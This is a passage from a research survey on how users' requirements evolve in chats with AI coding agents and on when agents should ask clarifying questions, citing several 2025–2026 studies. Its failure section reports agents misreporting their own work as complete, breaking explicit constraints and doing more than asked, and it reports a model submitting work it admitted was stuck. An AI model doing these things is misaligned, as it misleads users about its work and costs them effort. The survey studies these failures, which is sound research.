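Changing a specification when the needs behind it have not changed, as when a manager makes changes to satisfy his ego, also costs money and increases the mismatch between the specification and those needs. Davis and colleagues conclude that a specification should change in proportion to changes in the needs behind it.

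They offer no data, and their graphs have no scales. They also go too far in wanting to minimise the mismatch regardless of development cost, since meeting a real need can take more work than it is worth. In the government project, the customer rated 51 percent of the changes as very low value, and refusing some of those might have done little harm. The most valuable changes came from the customer's organisation and the project's vision. These also tended to be the most expensive, so a team that rejected changes on cost alone would have lost some of the best ones.

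### What changes when an agent does the rework

If an agent can cheaply rework the code, tests and user guide, the costs on McConnell's list should fall first. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools for reorganising software may already have flattened the cost curve, and agents could flatten it further. As development gets cheaper, the mismatch that concerns Davis and colleagues makes up more of the total cost, which strengthens the case for accepting a change.

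Faster rework does less to reduce the effort of reaching a decision. In the government project, changes involving one group of stakeholders took a median of 2 days to implement, compared with 4 days for two groups and 10 days for three or more. This may be because larger changes concern more people, and the figures don't include the time those people spent agreeing. An agent might do the 10 days' work in an hour, but the groups would still have to agree on what they want.

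The user also has to check each new version. If changes seem effortless, she may ask for many that matter little to her, and checking them may take her an afternoon. Some consequences lie outside the software, such as the appointments patients have already booked and the new schedule the receptionist has to learn. If the clinic runs on half-hour slots for a month before anyone notices the problem, it can't recover the appointments it lost, even if the agent corrects the page in a minute.

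## How requirements develop in real sessions with coding agents

A chat with a coding agent records more changes in requirements than change request forms do, since the forms include only the changes that somebody filed. In a chat, the user has to type nearly everything she wants from the agent. Some developers publish these chats with their code, and researchers have used them to study what people ask for after the first message.

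SWE-chat is one such collection. Baumann and colleagues gather its sessions from developers who have installed a logging tool called Entire and keep their code in public repositories. By September 2026 it had almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 user messages, over three times as many sessions as the first release in April. Many of the results changed as the collection grew, so papers that quote the first release give different figures.

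### Stable goals and frequent objections

Baumann and colleagues had a language model sort the sessions by type of user. Mind changers redirect the goal, "expert nitpickers" correct details of the work, and "vague requesters" describe the task in broad terms and leave the decisions to the agent. A fourth group contains the sessions that fit none of these descriptions.

Expert nitpickers were the most common type. Mind changers made up roughly one in fifteen sessions overall. Their share was 4.6 percent in "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that went into the project, and 8.0 percent in other sessions.

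Users objected to the agent's work far more often than they changed their goal. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, they pushed back in 45.7 percent of turns (a turn is one user message and the agent's response). They interrupted the agent while it was working in another 4.5 percent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, so users mostly had to volunteer the information it lacked.

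Many interruptions came just after the agent had finished a plan and before it had changed any code. Presenting a plan accounted for 0.1 percent of all the agents' actions but 14.7 percent of the last actions before an interruption. A plan seems to serve partly as a draft, because it gives the user something to react to while changes are still easy to make.

Pushback was most frequent, at 74 percent, in building user interfaces and in debugging version-control metadata, the data that track a project's history. The rate for user interfaces could be high because people learn what they want by looking at a screen, or because they spot faults more easily on one. Neither reason explains the rate for version-control metadata.

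### Requirements that arrive as complaints

Tang, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, AI assistants built into the editor where a programmer writes code. A model gave each message one or more of 20 labels. Opening messages differed from later ones:

| What the message does | Opening messages | Later messages |
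|---|---|---|
| Asks for something new | 15.9% | 4.0% |
| Supplies facts or material | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Sets rules for how the assistant should act | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Objects that the output runs but isn't what the user meant | 0.7% | 8.4% |
| Tells the assistant to carry on | 1.7% | 6.2% |

Users asked the assistant to build something new in only 5.9 percent of all messages, and to adjust existing or half-finished code in 24.8 percent. In another 24.0 percent they reported a failure, more often by describing what they saw than by pasting an error message. Tang and colleagues call this pattern progressive specification, in which the user outlines the task and then adds requirements by reacting to what the assistant produces.

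Some of these requirements look like bug reports. One user complained that a "table doesn't update until I refresh". This is a correction if the user had already asked for a table that updates itself; otherwise, the user is stating a requirement for the first time. Other messages, such as "Nope, still gray", make sense only in context. A third of all messages had 50 characters or fewer.

Some developers did revise their requirements. One asked to go back to a software library that the project had used before. Another had added a field to the server code and wanted the user interface to match, so the new requirement came from a change elsewhere in the system.

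Most larger tasks developed this way. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed completed tasks from chat logs, some of them private company logs. In 87.6 percent of these tasks, the result depended on requirements that the user added, clarified or revised after the first message. But the study included only tasks that changed between 100 and 5,000 lines of code, and smaller tasks probably need less discussion. In *Programming by Chat*, 58 percent of sessions had three user messages or fewer.

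Some requests also depend on what happened earlier in the session. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) includes this in its simulated users, who may raise a request only after a test fails or the agent tells them something new.

### What goes wrong and who repairs it

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the objections. The researchers combined editor chats like those in *Programming by Chat* with command-line sessions, including the first release of SWE-chat, to get 20,574 sessions. They used a model to search the sessions for mismatches between what the developer wanted and what the agent did. A second pass removed nearly half of the candidates because the chat did not support them, leaving 16,118 episodes of seven main forms. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one episode can take several forms.

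| Form of mismatch | Example | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | The developer wants a minimal database change, and the agent sets up a full migration | 38.3% |
| Misreading what the developer meant | The developer asks for pagination and gets a page that scrolls forever | 27.0% |
| Misreporting its own work | The agent confirms that a feature is complete, and it fails on first use | 22.6% |
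| Faulty code | A new test expects the wrong year | 17.8% |
| Wrong diagnosis | The agent blames outdated settings for errors in the project's own files | 11.6% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | The developer asks why a slide is in landscape format, and the agent changes the format | 10.2% |
| Faulty commands | The agent uses the syntax of a different command line | 2.9% |

In these objections, developers more often had to repeat a requirement than supply a missing one. The model attributed 36.5 percent of the episodes to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction and 15.4 percent to an instruction that left something open. It could not determine a cause for 26.9 percent. Incomplete instructions were most often the cause when the agent misread what the developer meant, accounting for 44.1 percent of those cases. The developer who asked for pagination, for example, had not said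 that she expected buttons for moving between pages.

The chats showed a resolution in only 9.3 percent of episodes. In 91.5 percent of those resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Developers took over in 5.5 percent, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0 percent. The 3.0 percent figure isn't a fair measure of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the study counted a mismatch only if the developer objected to it in the chat, which usually excluded errors the agent fixed before the developer said anything. Many of the episodes with no visible resolution may also have ended well, since people tend to report failures and don't always mention that something now works.

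In 90.5 percent of episodes, the mismatch took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did not damage the system. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo. The effort can still add up. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that when an agent had misreported its work, sorting out the problem took a median of three user messages. In one case, a user noticed that the number of pending tasks had jumped from 6 to 14, and the agent recounted and found 10.

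The number of mismatches per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a smaller share of them over time, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a larger share. Agents seem to have improved more at programming than at keeping to what the developer has already told them.

### How far the labels support this reading

This evidence suggests that users who object to an agent's work are mostly repeating what they wanted or adding missing details, and few change the goal. How far it supports that conclusion depends on what the labels mean, and the clinic manager's remarks are a useful test.

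In SWE-chat, the label "correction" covers changed requirements as well as missing context and misunderstandings. The Wednesday closing would probably get this label, but the slot with any doctor and the letter to patients would count as ordinary progress. The twenty-minute slots could be labeled either way, because the instructions to the model list a change of requirements as pushback but treat "change the button color to blue" as ordinary progress. The pushback rate therefore misses some requirement changes and includes many messages that don't change any requirement.

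The mind-changer label has a similar problem. The model had to choose the dominant pattern of a session and give little weight to any one incident, so it may have missed users who reversed a single decision. But it also had to use the label in most cases where a user pursued several goals and the goal changed, which could include users who had moved on to another task. In the paper's example, a user first wants to hide a command and then decides to remove it, which revises one requirement, much like the manager's change to the slot length.

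The model also made mistakes. Its labels matched human labels on the type of user in 69 of 100 sessions, and on whether a message was pushback at all in 79 of 100. A random sample of 100 sessions would contain only about seven mind changers, too few to show how reliably the model finds them. If it wrongly gave that label to 3 percent of the other sessions, over 40 percent of the reported mind changers would be errors. Baumann and colleagues advise against taking the labels at face value.

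The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the broad finding is less likely to be wrong. If half of all sessions contained a change of goal, the model would have missed nearly nine in ten of those sessions.

Individual requirements may still change often, since a user can want the same booking page all afternoon and revise half of its details. In *Programming by Chat*, the label for adjusting code covers constraints the user forgot to mention, changes of mind and ideas prompted by seeing the result. Its 24.8 percent share can't be divided among the three, so the data don't show how many requirements were emergent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* doesn't show this either, because it looked for failures by the agent and had no category for users who changed their minds.

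### Whose sessions these are

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* draws much of its material from the same sources as the other two main studies, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

Their users are early adopters who publish their chats. About 16 percent of the SWE-chat sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company that makes the logging tool. In *Programming by Chat*, two-thirds of the projects had a single contributor, and the typical project had been active for four days. Someone who works alone on a four-day project has no customer or colleague to bring new demands. SWE-chat also omits sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent produced, as some people may do when they change their minds completely.

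*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analysed company data from 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. Of the 13,530 sessions that changed code, 53 percent opened with a clear description of a symptom and no suggestion about its cause. The paper sorted messages by how users described a problem, so its figures don't show how often users later wanted something different.

Half of the Claude Code turns in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds or less, so users could respond to results almost immediately. This may be why they gave their requirements in such small pieces. A manager who leaves an agent alone for an afternoon may come back with five changes at once, as in the clinic, and some of them may affect work that the agent has already built on.

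All of these sessions concern programming. *Programming by Chat* cites a comparable study of writing, in which Mysore and colleagues classified people's follow-up messages to a language model and found that a few typical patterns accounted for much of the variation between sessions. The mix of messages probably differs between programming and writing. Because a letter to patients can't crash, its author has fewer failures to report, and more of her messages would presumably concern what the letter should say. The clinic manager also differs from the expert nitpickers in SWE-chat, who know a lot about software. She can tell the agent that the clinic closes on Wednesday afternoons, but she is unlikely to notice that the agent has stored the slot length in four places.

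## Asking clarifying questions before and during the work

In the SWE-chat sessions, agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, and the agent that built the booking page didn't ask about opening hours. Questions can prevent mistakes, but they also take up the user's time. The manager delegated the page so that she could do other work, and an agent that checks every detail with her leaves her less time for it.

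### When a question is worth the interruption

The value of information measures how much an answer would improve a decision. The idea comes from the decision theory of the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents. For a question q,

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(y) − V(now)

V(now) is the agent's expected result from the best action it could take without asking. V(y) is its expected result after hearing answer y, p(y) is the probability of that answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The agent subtracts a penalty for interrupting the user from each question's value, asks the question with the highest remainder, and gets to work once no question has a remainder above zero.

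Suppose the manager's request doesn't mention opening hours, and the agent sees a 30 percent chance that the clinic closes on some afternoon. If it wrongly assumes a regular week, patients will book appointments that nobody can keep, and the manager will spend 90 minutes sorting them out. Building the page without asking therefore has an expected loss of 0.3 × 90 = 27 minutes. With the answer, the agent builds the right calendar in either case and the loss is zero, so the answer is worth 27 minutes. If replying takes the manager 5 minutes, asking saves her 22 on average. Other circumstances give other results:

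| Situation | Value of the answer (minutes) | Cost of asking (minutes) | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has only the manager's request | 0.3 × 90 = 27 | 5 | Yes |
| The agent could add a screen where she enters the hours herself, which would take her 10 minutes | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| She is in a meeting that the message would disrupt | 27 | 30 | No |
| The agent finds the hours on the clinic's website, with a 2 percent chance that they are out of date | 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 | 5 | No |
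| The agent has to guess the colour of a button, with a 50 percent chance of a colour she dislikes and 2 minutes to correct it | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 5 | No |

Many agents use a simpler rule, asking whenever their confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 60 percent, the agent would ask about the button, where it is 50 percent sure, but not about the opening hours, where it is 70 percent sure. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed animals, worth 1 point, with diagnoses, worth 10, their method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold.

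The researchers set those points, but a real user rarely tells the agent how bad a mistake would be. The agent also has to supply the probabilities. If it never considers that a clinic might close on a weekday afternoon, it gives that a probability of zero, and the formula gives no value to asking about it.

An answer also has no value if it wouldn't change what the agent does. *CONTRA* (2026) applies this to coding agents by looking for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour. With a limit of five questions per task, this balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding needless ones better than letting the model choose the questions.

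Agents adjust how often they ask questions when told how busy the user is. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was sitting beside it, ready to answer, and in others that the user was a busy executive. It asked the attentive user 266 questions and the executive 124, over 300 runs each. Answers raised its average score by 25.6 percentage points with the attentive user and 16.7 with the executive, about a third less.

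### Noticing that something is missing

An agent has to notice that information is missing before it can decide whether to ask for it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each report until it conveyed the general problem without the details needed to solve it. A coding agent then got the full report, the short one, or the short one plus a simulated user who knew the full report and could answer questions.

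When the instructions required questions, every model solved more problems than it did with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent of its own. Without that instruction, the models almost never asked questions.

In a second experiment, the agents received full and short reports at random and could decide whether to ask questions. Ideally, they would have asked only about the short ones. With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44 percent of the short reports. When the instruction stressed that questions were critical to success, that share fell to 18 percent, and it asked about only 3 percent of the full reports. The same instruction made Llama ask about nearly everything, including 93 percent of the full reports, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction.

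These tests may have made gaps unusually easy to notice, because the short reports were much vaguer than most incomplete reports that people write. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also looked for questions only in the first three turns, while many gaps appear later. For instance, until the booking agent writes the code that saves a booking, it may not consider what happens when two patients pick the same slot.

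*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around gaps of this kind, half in software repair and half in writing database queries. Human annotators planted 1,131 gaps, usually three to five in each task. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick, and others contain contradictory requirements. The agent could question a simulated human, who gave the missing information only if the question targeted one of the gaps.

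Most of these gaps were hard to find by reading the request. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of them when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent from the request alone. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts, both with all the information and when it had to ask for what was missing. It also shows the share of gaps that the model's questions resolved.

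| Model | Database: full information | Database: must ask | Gaps resolved | Software: full information | Software: must ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

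The drop is so large partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 60 percent chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in 13 percent of attempts and succeed at least once in three attempts 34 percent of the time. That is close to what Gemini and Claude achieved on the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues had also discarded tasks that agents could solve by guessing, so the success rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests, where many guesses turn out right.

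Their main measure, Ask-F1, also penalises needless questions. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of questions that target a gap, and recall, the share of gaps that questions resolve. An agent that asks fifty questions to resolve four of five gaps has a precision of 8 percent and scores only 14.5 percent. On the database tasks, Claude scored 57.5 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex 22.3 percent.

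The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models usually acted on a mistaken belief without noticing that anything was missing. Claude sometimes noticed but didn't act on it. In 45 percent of the Claude failures that the researchers classified as alignment failures, one of three categories, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

### Inferring, asking and using the answer

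When an agent notices a gap, it should check whether it can fill the gap without the user. Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could already solve and removed four kinds of information: the goal (what to deliver), a constraint (such as a threshold), an input (such as the location of a file) or the context. When they ran agents on the altered tasks, some removals made every attempt fail, some made the outcome vary, and some did no harm because the agent worked out what was missing. They kept 285 task variants, some of each type, from tests of tool use, office work and software repair.

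Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting the detail, because agents tended to guess confidently which file was meant.

On the software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly inferred what was missing, asking questions in only 11 percent of runs. It solved 79 percent of the variants in at least one of three attempts, no more than when it couldn't ask. GPT-5.2 was worse at inferring and solved 69 percent when it couldn't ask, but it solved 91 percent when it could, asking in 81 percent of runs. Sonnet would probably have solved more if it had asked more often.

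The user also has to be able to answer the question. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking about four questions per task, mostly about what the program did wrong. Qwen 3 Coder asked six and got about as much information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the person reporting the problem would not know.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) compared questions that could be answered from the full problem report with questions that could not. The answerable questions tended to be about things a user can observe, such as the address shown in an error message, while the unanswerable ones were about the program's internal state. The booking agent could therefore ask the manager what a patient should see when someone else has just taken the slot, but it should not ask how the database should lock a record.

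*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) lists similar mistakes by human interviewers, including questions that don't suit the person's knowledge and questions that combine several requirements. Agents often combine requirements too. When a language model reviewed the questions in LHAW, the most common fault overall was packing several questions into one. The reviewer found fault with the wording in 97 percent of GPT-5.2's runs that contained a question. Combining questions may not be a serious fault, since GPT-5.2 gained at least as much from asking as any other model on the tool-use and software tasks, and several questions in one message interrupt the user only once.

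Even a good answer may not help if the agent doesn't use it. When Qwen 3 Coder learned from the user which files to change, it searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52.4 percent of the problems where it had this information and 55.4 percent of those where it didn't. The answers brought no visible benefit, but the comparison doesn't show that they did harm, because the two sets of problems may have differed.

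*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent understood what a client wanted separately from how well it built the software. The researchers turned 100 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, into tasks with an incomplete request and a simulated client. An agent questioned the client until it decided it was ready. The researchers then started two separate runs from that conversation. In one, the agent built the software without further help, and in the other it answered questions about what the client wanted.

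GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5 percent for its answers and building working software in 67 of the 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0 percent and completed 63. Across nine models, those that understood the client better also built working software more often (correlation 0.89), though stronger models may simply be better at both. Current models can evidently learn most of what a client wants when their instructions require them to ask. The test doesn't show whether they would ask without being told to.

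### When the answer arrives

A question about slot length is worth more before the agent has built anything on half-hour slots. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit on the value of an answer at time t:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Commitment, C(t), is the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If an answer would have saved 60 minutes at the start, and 40 percent of the work now depends on the missing information, the answer can save at most 36 minutes. Gulati and colleagues expected commitment to grow quickly when the goal is missing, because every later step depends on it, and more evenly when an input is missing.

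The formula is more useful as an explanation than as a measurement. Taken literally, it makes an answer worthless as soon as the first action depends on the missing information, because C(t) is then 1. It also assumes that the agent can't undo its work, although it can often rewrite code.

To measure the effect of timing, the researchers took 84 of the LHAW variants and supplied the missing information themselves instead of letting the agent ask. A message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions that the agent needed with a complete request. In other runs, the agent had the complete request from the start or never got the missing information. The experiment included 6,048 runs with four models. Because the message arrived whether or not the agent had noticed a gap, the design separates the value of an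 answer from the agent's skill at asking.

The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. Each case is one task variant paired with one model. MCP-Atlas tests tool use and SWE-Bench Pro tests software repair.

| Missing information | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 18 |
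| MCP-Atlas: input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 28 |
| MCP-Atlas: constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 23 |
| MCP-Atlas: context | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 24 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 31 |
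| SWE-Bench Pro: context | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 12 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned a missing goal 10 percent of the way through the work had a success rate of 0.78, nearly as high as if the request had included it, compared with 0.40 for agents that never learned it. Most of this benefit was gone by 30 percent. The value of learning a missing input fell more slowly, from 0.46 at 10 percent to 0.36 at the halfway point, but it was smaller to begin with.

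The paper's results don't support the stronger claim in its abstract that any kind of clarification in the second half of a run leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On MCP-Atlas, success fell clearly below the rate for never asking only when clarification about inputs came 90 percent of the way through the run or clarification about context came at 70 percent. These differences amount to about two cases and one case, so both could be chance. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers of every kind still left agents better off than no answer. On the office tasks of TheAgentCompany, agents did slightly better with late answers about inputs than with none (0.21 against 0.19) and no better with late answers about goals, and every attempt with a missing constraint failed. An agent that avoided late questions because of the abstract would miss useful answers, at least in software repair.

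Late answers wasted work. On the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when the answer came 10 percent of the way through the task to 21.7 percent when it came 90 percent of the way through. Some of those actions may still have taught the agent something.

The 10 percent mark also needs care when applied to longer runs, because MCP-Atlas runs took only 6 to 20 actions and the early message arrived after the first or second. An agent that works all afternoon could spend half an hour building the wrong thing before it reaches 10 percent, so it is safer to confirm the goal before starting.

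Human clients also seem to settle many of their requirements early. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues analysed, an average of 69.2 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. However, the timestamps don't show when the freelancers started building.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask questions, in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none, though all three were told that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through and Claude halfway through, well after the best time to settle a goal.

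The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, even though all of the sessions lacked information and it asked questions in only half of them. The rates depend heavily on the set-up. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, on tasks from the same office simulation, GPT-5.2 asked in 87 percent of runs, Claude in 79 percent and Gemini in 32 percent.

### Training models to ask

Ordinary training can discourage questions because people rating single replies often find an immediate answer more helpful than a question, even if the question would lead to a better answer. In 2025, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi addressed this by judging each reply on how the conversation would continue. More recent methods mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and learns from rewards.

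| Method | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| HiL-Bench training | Questions that target a gap, with a penalty for irrelevant or repeated ones and a final reward for the share of gaps found |
| Asking What Matters | Questions about information that helps to solve the task and that users can provide |
| CIGAsk | Answers that make the correct result more probable, and the right choice between asking and answering |

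After Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and succeeded more often on new tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about when to ask. The small model in *Asking What Matters* helped a coding agent solve 36.8 percent of problems, the same share as GPT-5, while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

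Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, developed CIGAsk after finding that models given only written instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. They reward a question by comparing how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly measures how far a reply shifts the model's belief towards the user's true goal. This measure ignores how serious a mistake would be. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) comes closer to the value of information because it rewards questions by how much they improve the result.

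How often a model asks clarifying questions is a poor guide to how well it has learned when to ask. A model trained with *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague requests and correctly judged whether it needed to ask in 83.95 percent of all cases. Models trained with other methods asked at similar rates but were much less accurate, because they also asked when nothing was missing.

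### Requirements the user does not have yet

Most of these methods and tests depend on a simulated user who knows everything the agent needs. Ambig-SWE, LHAW and HiL-Bench started with a complete task and hid part of it, so every planted gap had an answer. Li and colleagues took their requirements from real conversations but fixed them before the simulated client spoke. Such tests can show how well an agent would find out about the Wednesday closing, but not how it would deal with an emergent requirement such as the slot with any doctor.

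Sometimes nobody knows the answer to a clarifying question. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a grading system built by one person who was its developer, its user and the expert on grading. On the third day, a feature that matched its specification exactly caused a problem. This is one person's experience, but poor communication between user and developer can't have been the cause, since they were the same person. The report separates "knowable" requirements, such as legal compliance, from "discoverable" ones, which become clear when a version is running. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) draws a similar distinction from earlier research, according to which interviews work well for getting a general overview and clearing up misunderstandings, while prototypes help with requirements that people can't express or haven't yet determined.

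An agent that thinks of a new feature can still suggest it in a question. But people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, so the user might say yes and then change her mind when she sees the page.

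## Showing several drafts to find out what the user wants

An agent can also build two rough versions of the booking page and let the manager choose. In one, patients first pick a doctor. In the other, they first see a list of free times. If the agent only asked her, "Should patients search by doctor or by time?", she would have to imagine both pages, and the question would cover only a difference the agent thought to name. When she sees the pages, she can also object to decisions nobody has mentioned, such as whether a patient must give a date of birth.

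People also state rules they don't follow. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked participants which e-mail addresses a website should accept. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted "user@domain.edu", which an agent following the written rule would have rejected.

### How much a choice can reveal

A bit is the information needed to pick one of two equally likely possibilities. The user's choice among k drafts gives at most log₂(k) bits, so two drafts give at most 1 bit, four give 2 and eight give 3. Each further bit doubles the number of drafts the user has to look at. The drafts also have to differ on the undecided point. Eight pages that all start with the doctor but differ in colour can give 3 bits about colour and none about how patients should search.

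Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the manager wants patients to choose a doctor before a time. Independently, it thinks there is a 75 percent chance that she wants the page to confirm bookings instantly, without the receptionist's approval. That makes four possible intentions. The agent shows her two pages with instant confirmation, one starting with doctors and the other with times. It allows a 10 percent chance that she picks the wrong page for what she wants, perhaps because she likes the colours. She picks the page that starts with times.

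The agent updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each intention by the chance that a user with that intention would make this choice, then divides each product by their sum, 0.42.

| What she wants | Before | Chance of this choice | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor first, instant confirmation | 45% | 10% | 0.045 | 10.7% |
| Doctor first, receptionist approves | 15% | 10% | 0.015 | 3.6% |
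| Time first, instant confirmation | 30% | 90% | 0.270 | 64.3% |
| Time first, receptionist approves | 10% | 90% | 0.090 | 21.4% |

The probability that she wants patients to start with a time has risen from 40 to 86 percent. The probability that she wants the receptionist to approve bookings is still 25 percent, because the two pages did not differ on that point. Before she chose, the agent could expect to gain about 0.51 bits of information from her choice. This is less than 1 bit mostly because she might pick the wrong page by mistake. Showing all four combinations would have doubled her reading and roughly doubled the expected gain, to about 1.01 bits, assuming an 85 percent chance that she would pick the right one and a 5 percent chance for each of the others.

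The same reasoning applies to questions. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025), the agent generates several candidate solutions and asks the question whose possible answers divide them most evenly. If a question has n possible answers that divide the candidates into equal groups, the agent gains log₂(n) bits of information from the reply. The most informative question would therefore list every candidate and ask which one is right, but the user would have to examine them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer questions with few answers and an even split. They treat all candidates as equally likely and don't account for mistaken answers.

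By this arithmetic, a choice between two drafts gives the agent no more information than a yes-or-no question. Drafts do better only if the user makes fewer mistakes about things she can see, or if she says more than which draft she prefers. Her choice among k drafts gives at most log₂(k) bits, but that limit doesn't apply to her comments. A comment like "Neither, let them take the first free slot with anyone" can tell the agent more than the choice does, and it is easier to think of while looking at a draft.

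The user can also keep the draft she likes best. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) scores a set of options by how good the user's favourite among them is likely to be. By that measure, a set of booking pages is good if, whatever the manager turns out to want, one of them suits her, so near copies add little. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) notes that, under several models of how people choose, the best set of items to recommend is also the best set to ask about. If that holds for drafts, the agent doesn't need to include weak ones just to learn from her reaction.

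### Experiments with parallel designs

Comparison also makes people more critical, as Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues found in *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006). They had 48 students and recent graduates try a home thermostat drawn on index cards, while an assistant swapped the cards to simulate the computer's responses. One design used dials, one drop-down lists and one timelines. Thirty-six people each saw a single design and twelve saw all three. The table gives the average ratings out of 10.

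| Design | Seen alone | Seen with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Dials | 9.08 | 8.13 |
| Lists | 8.83 | 8.39 |
| Timelines | 7.92 | 6.89 |

In the half of the recordings that the researchers analysed, people who saw all three designs made fewer positive comments about each one, though the drop for the lists could be due to chance. Negative comments about the timelines, the least popular design, rose from an average of 1.9 to 5.1 per person.

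None of the 36 people who saw one design rejected it, while three of the twelve who saw all three rejected one. But each of those twelve viewed three designs, so both groups had 36 viewings in total. The difference between three rejections and none could be chance. Tohidi and colleagues assume that the lower ratings from people who saw all three designs were better informed, though they had no independent measure of quality. They suggest that people who see a single design are reluctant to disappoint the person who shows it to them. Users may feel less of that reluctance when software shows them the design.

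People who saw three designs did not suggest more substantial improvements. So the manager may be able to tell the agent which page she dislikes and why, but leave it to find a better one.

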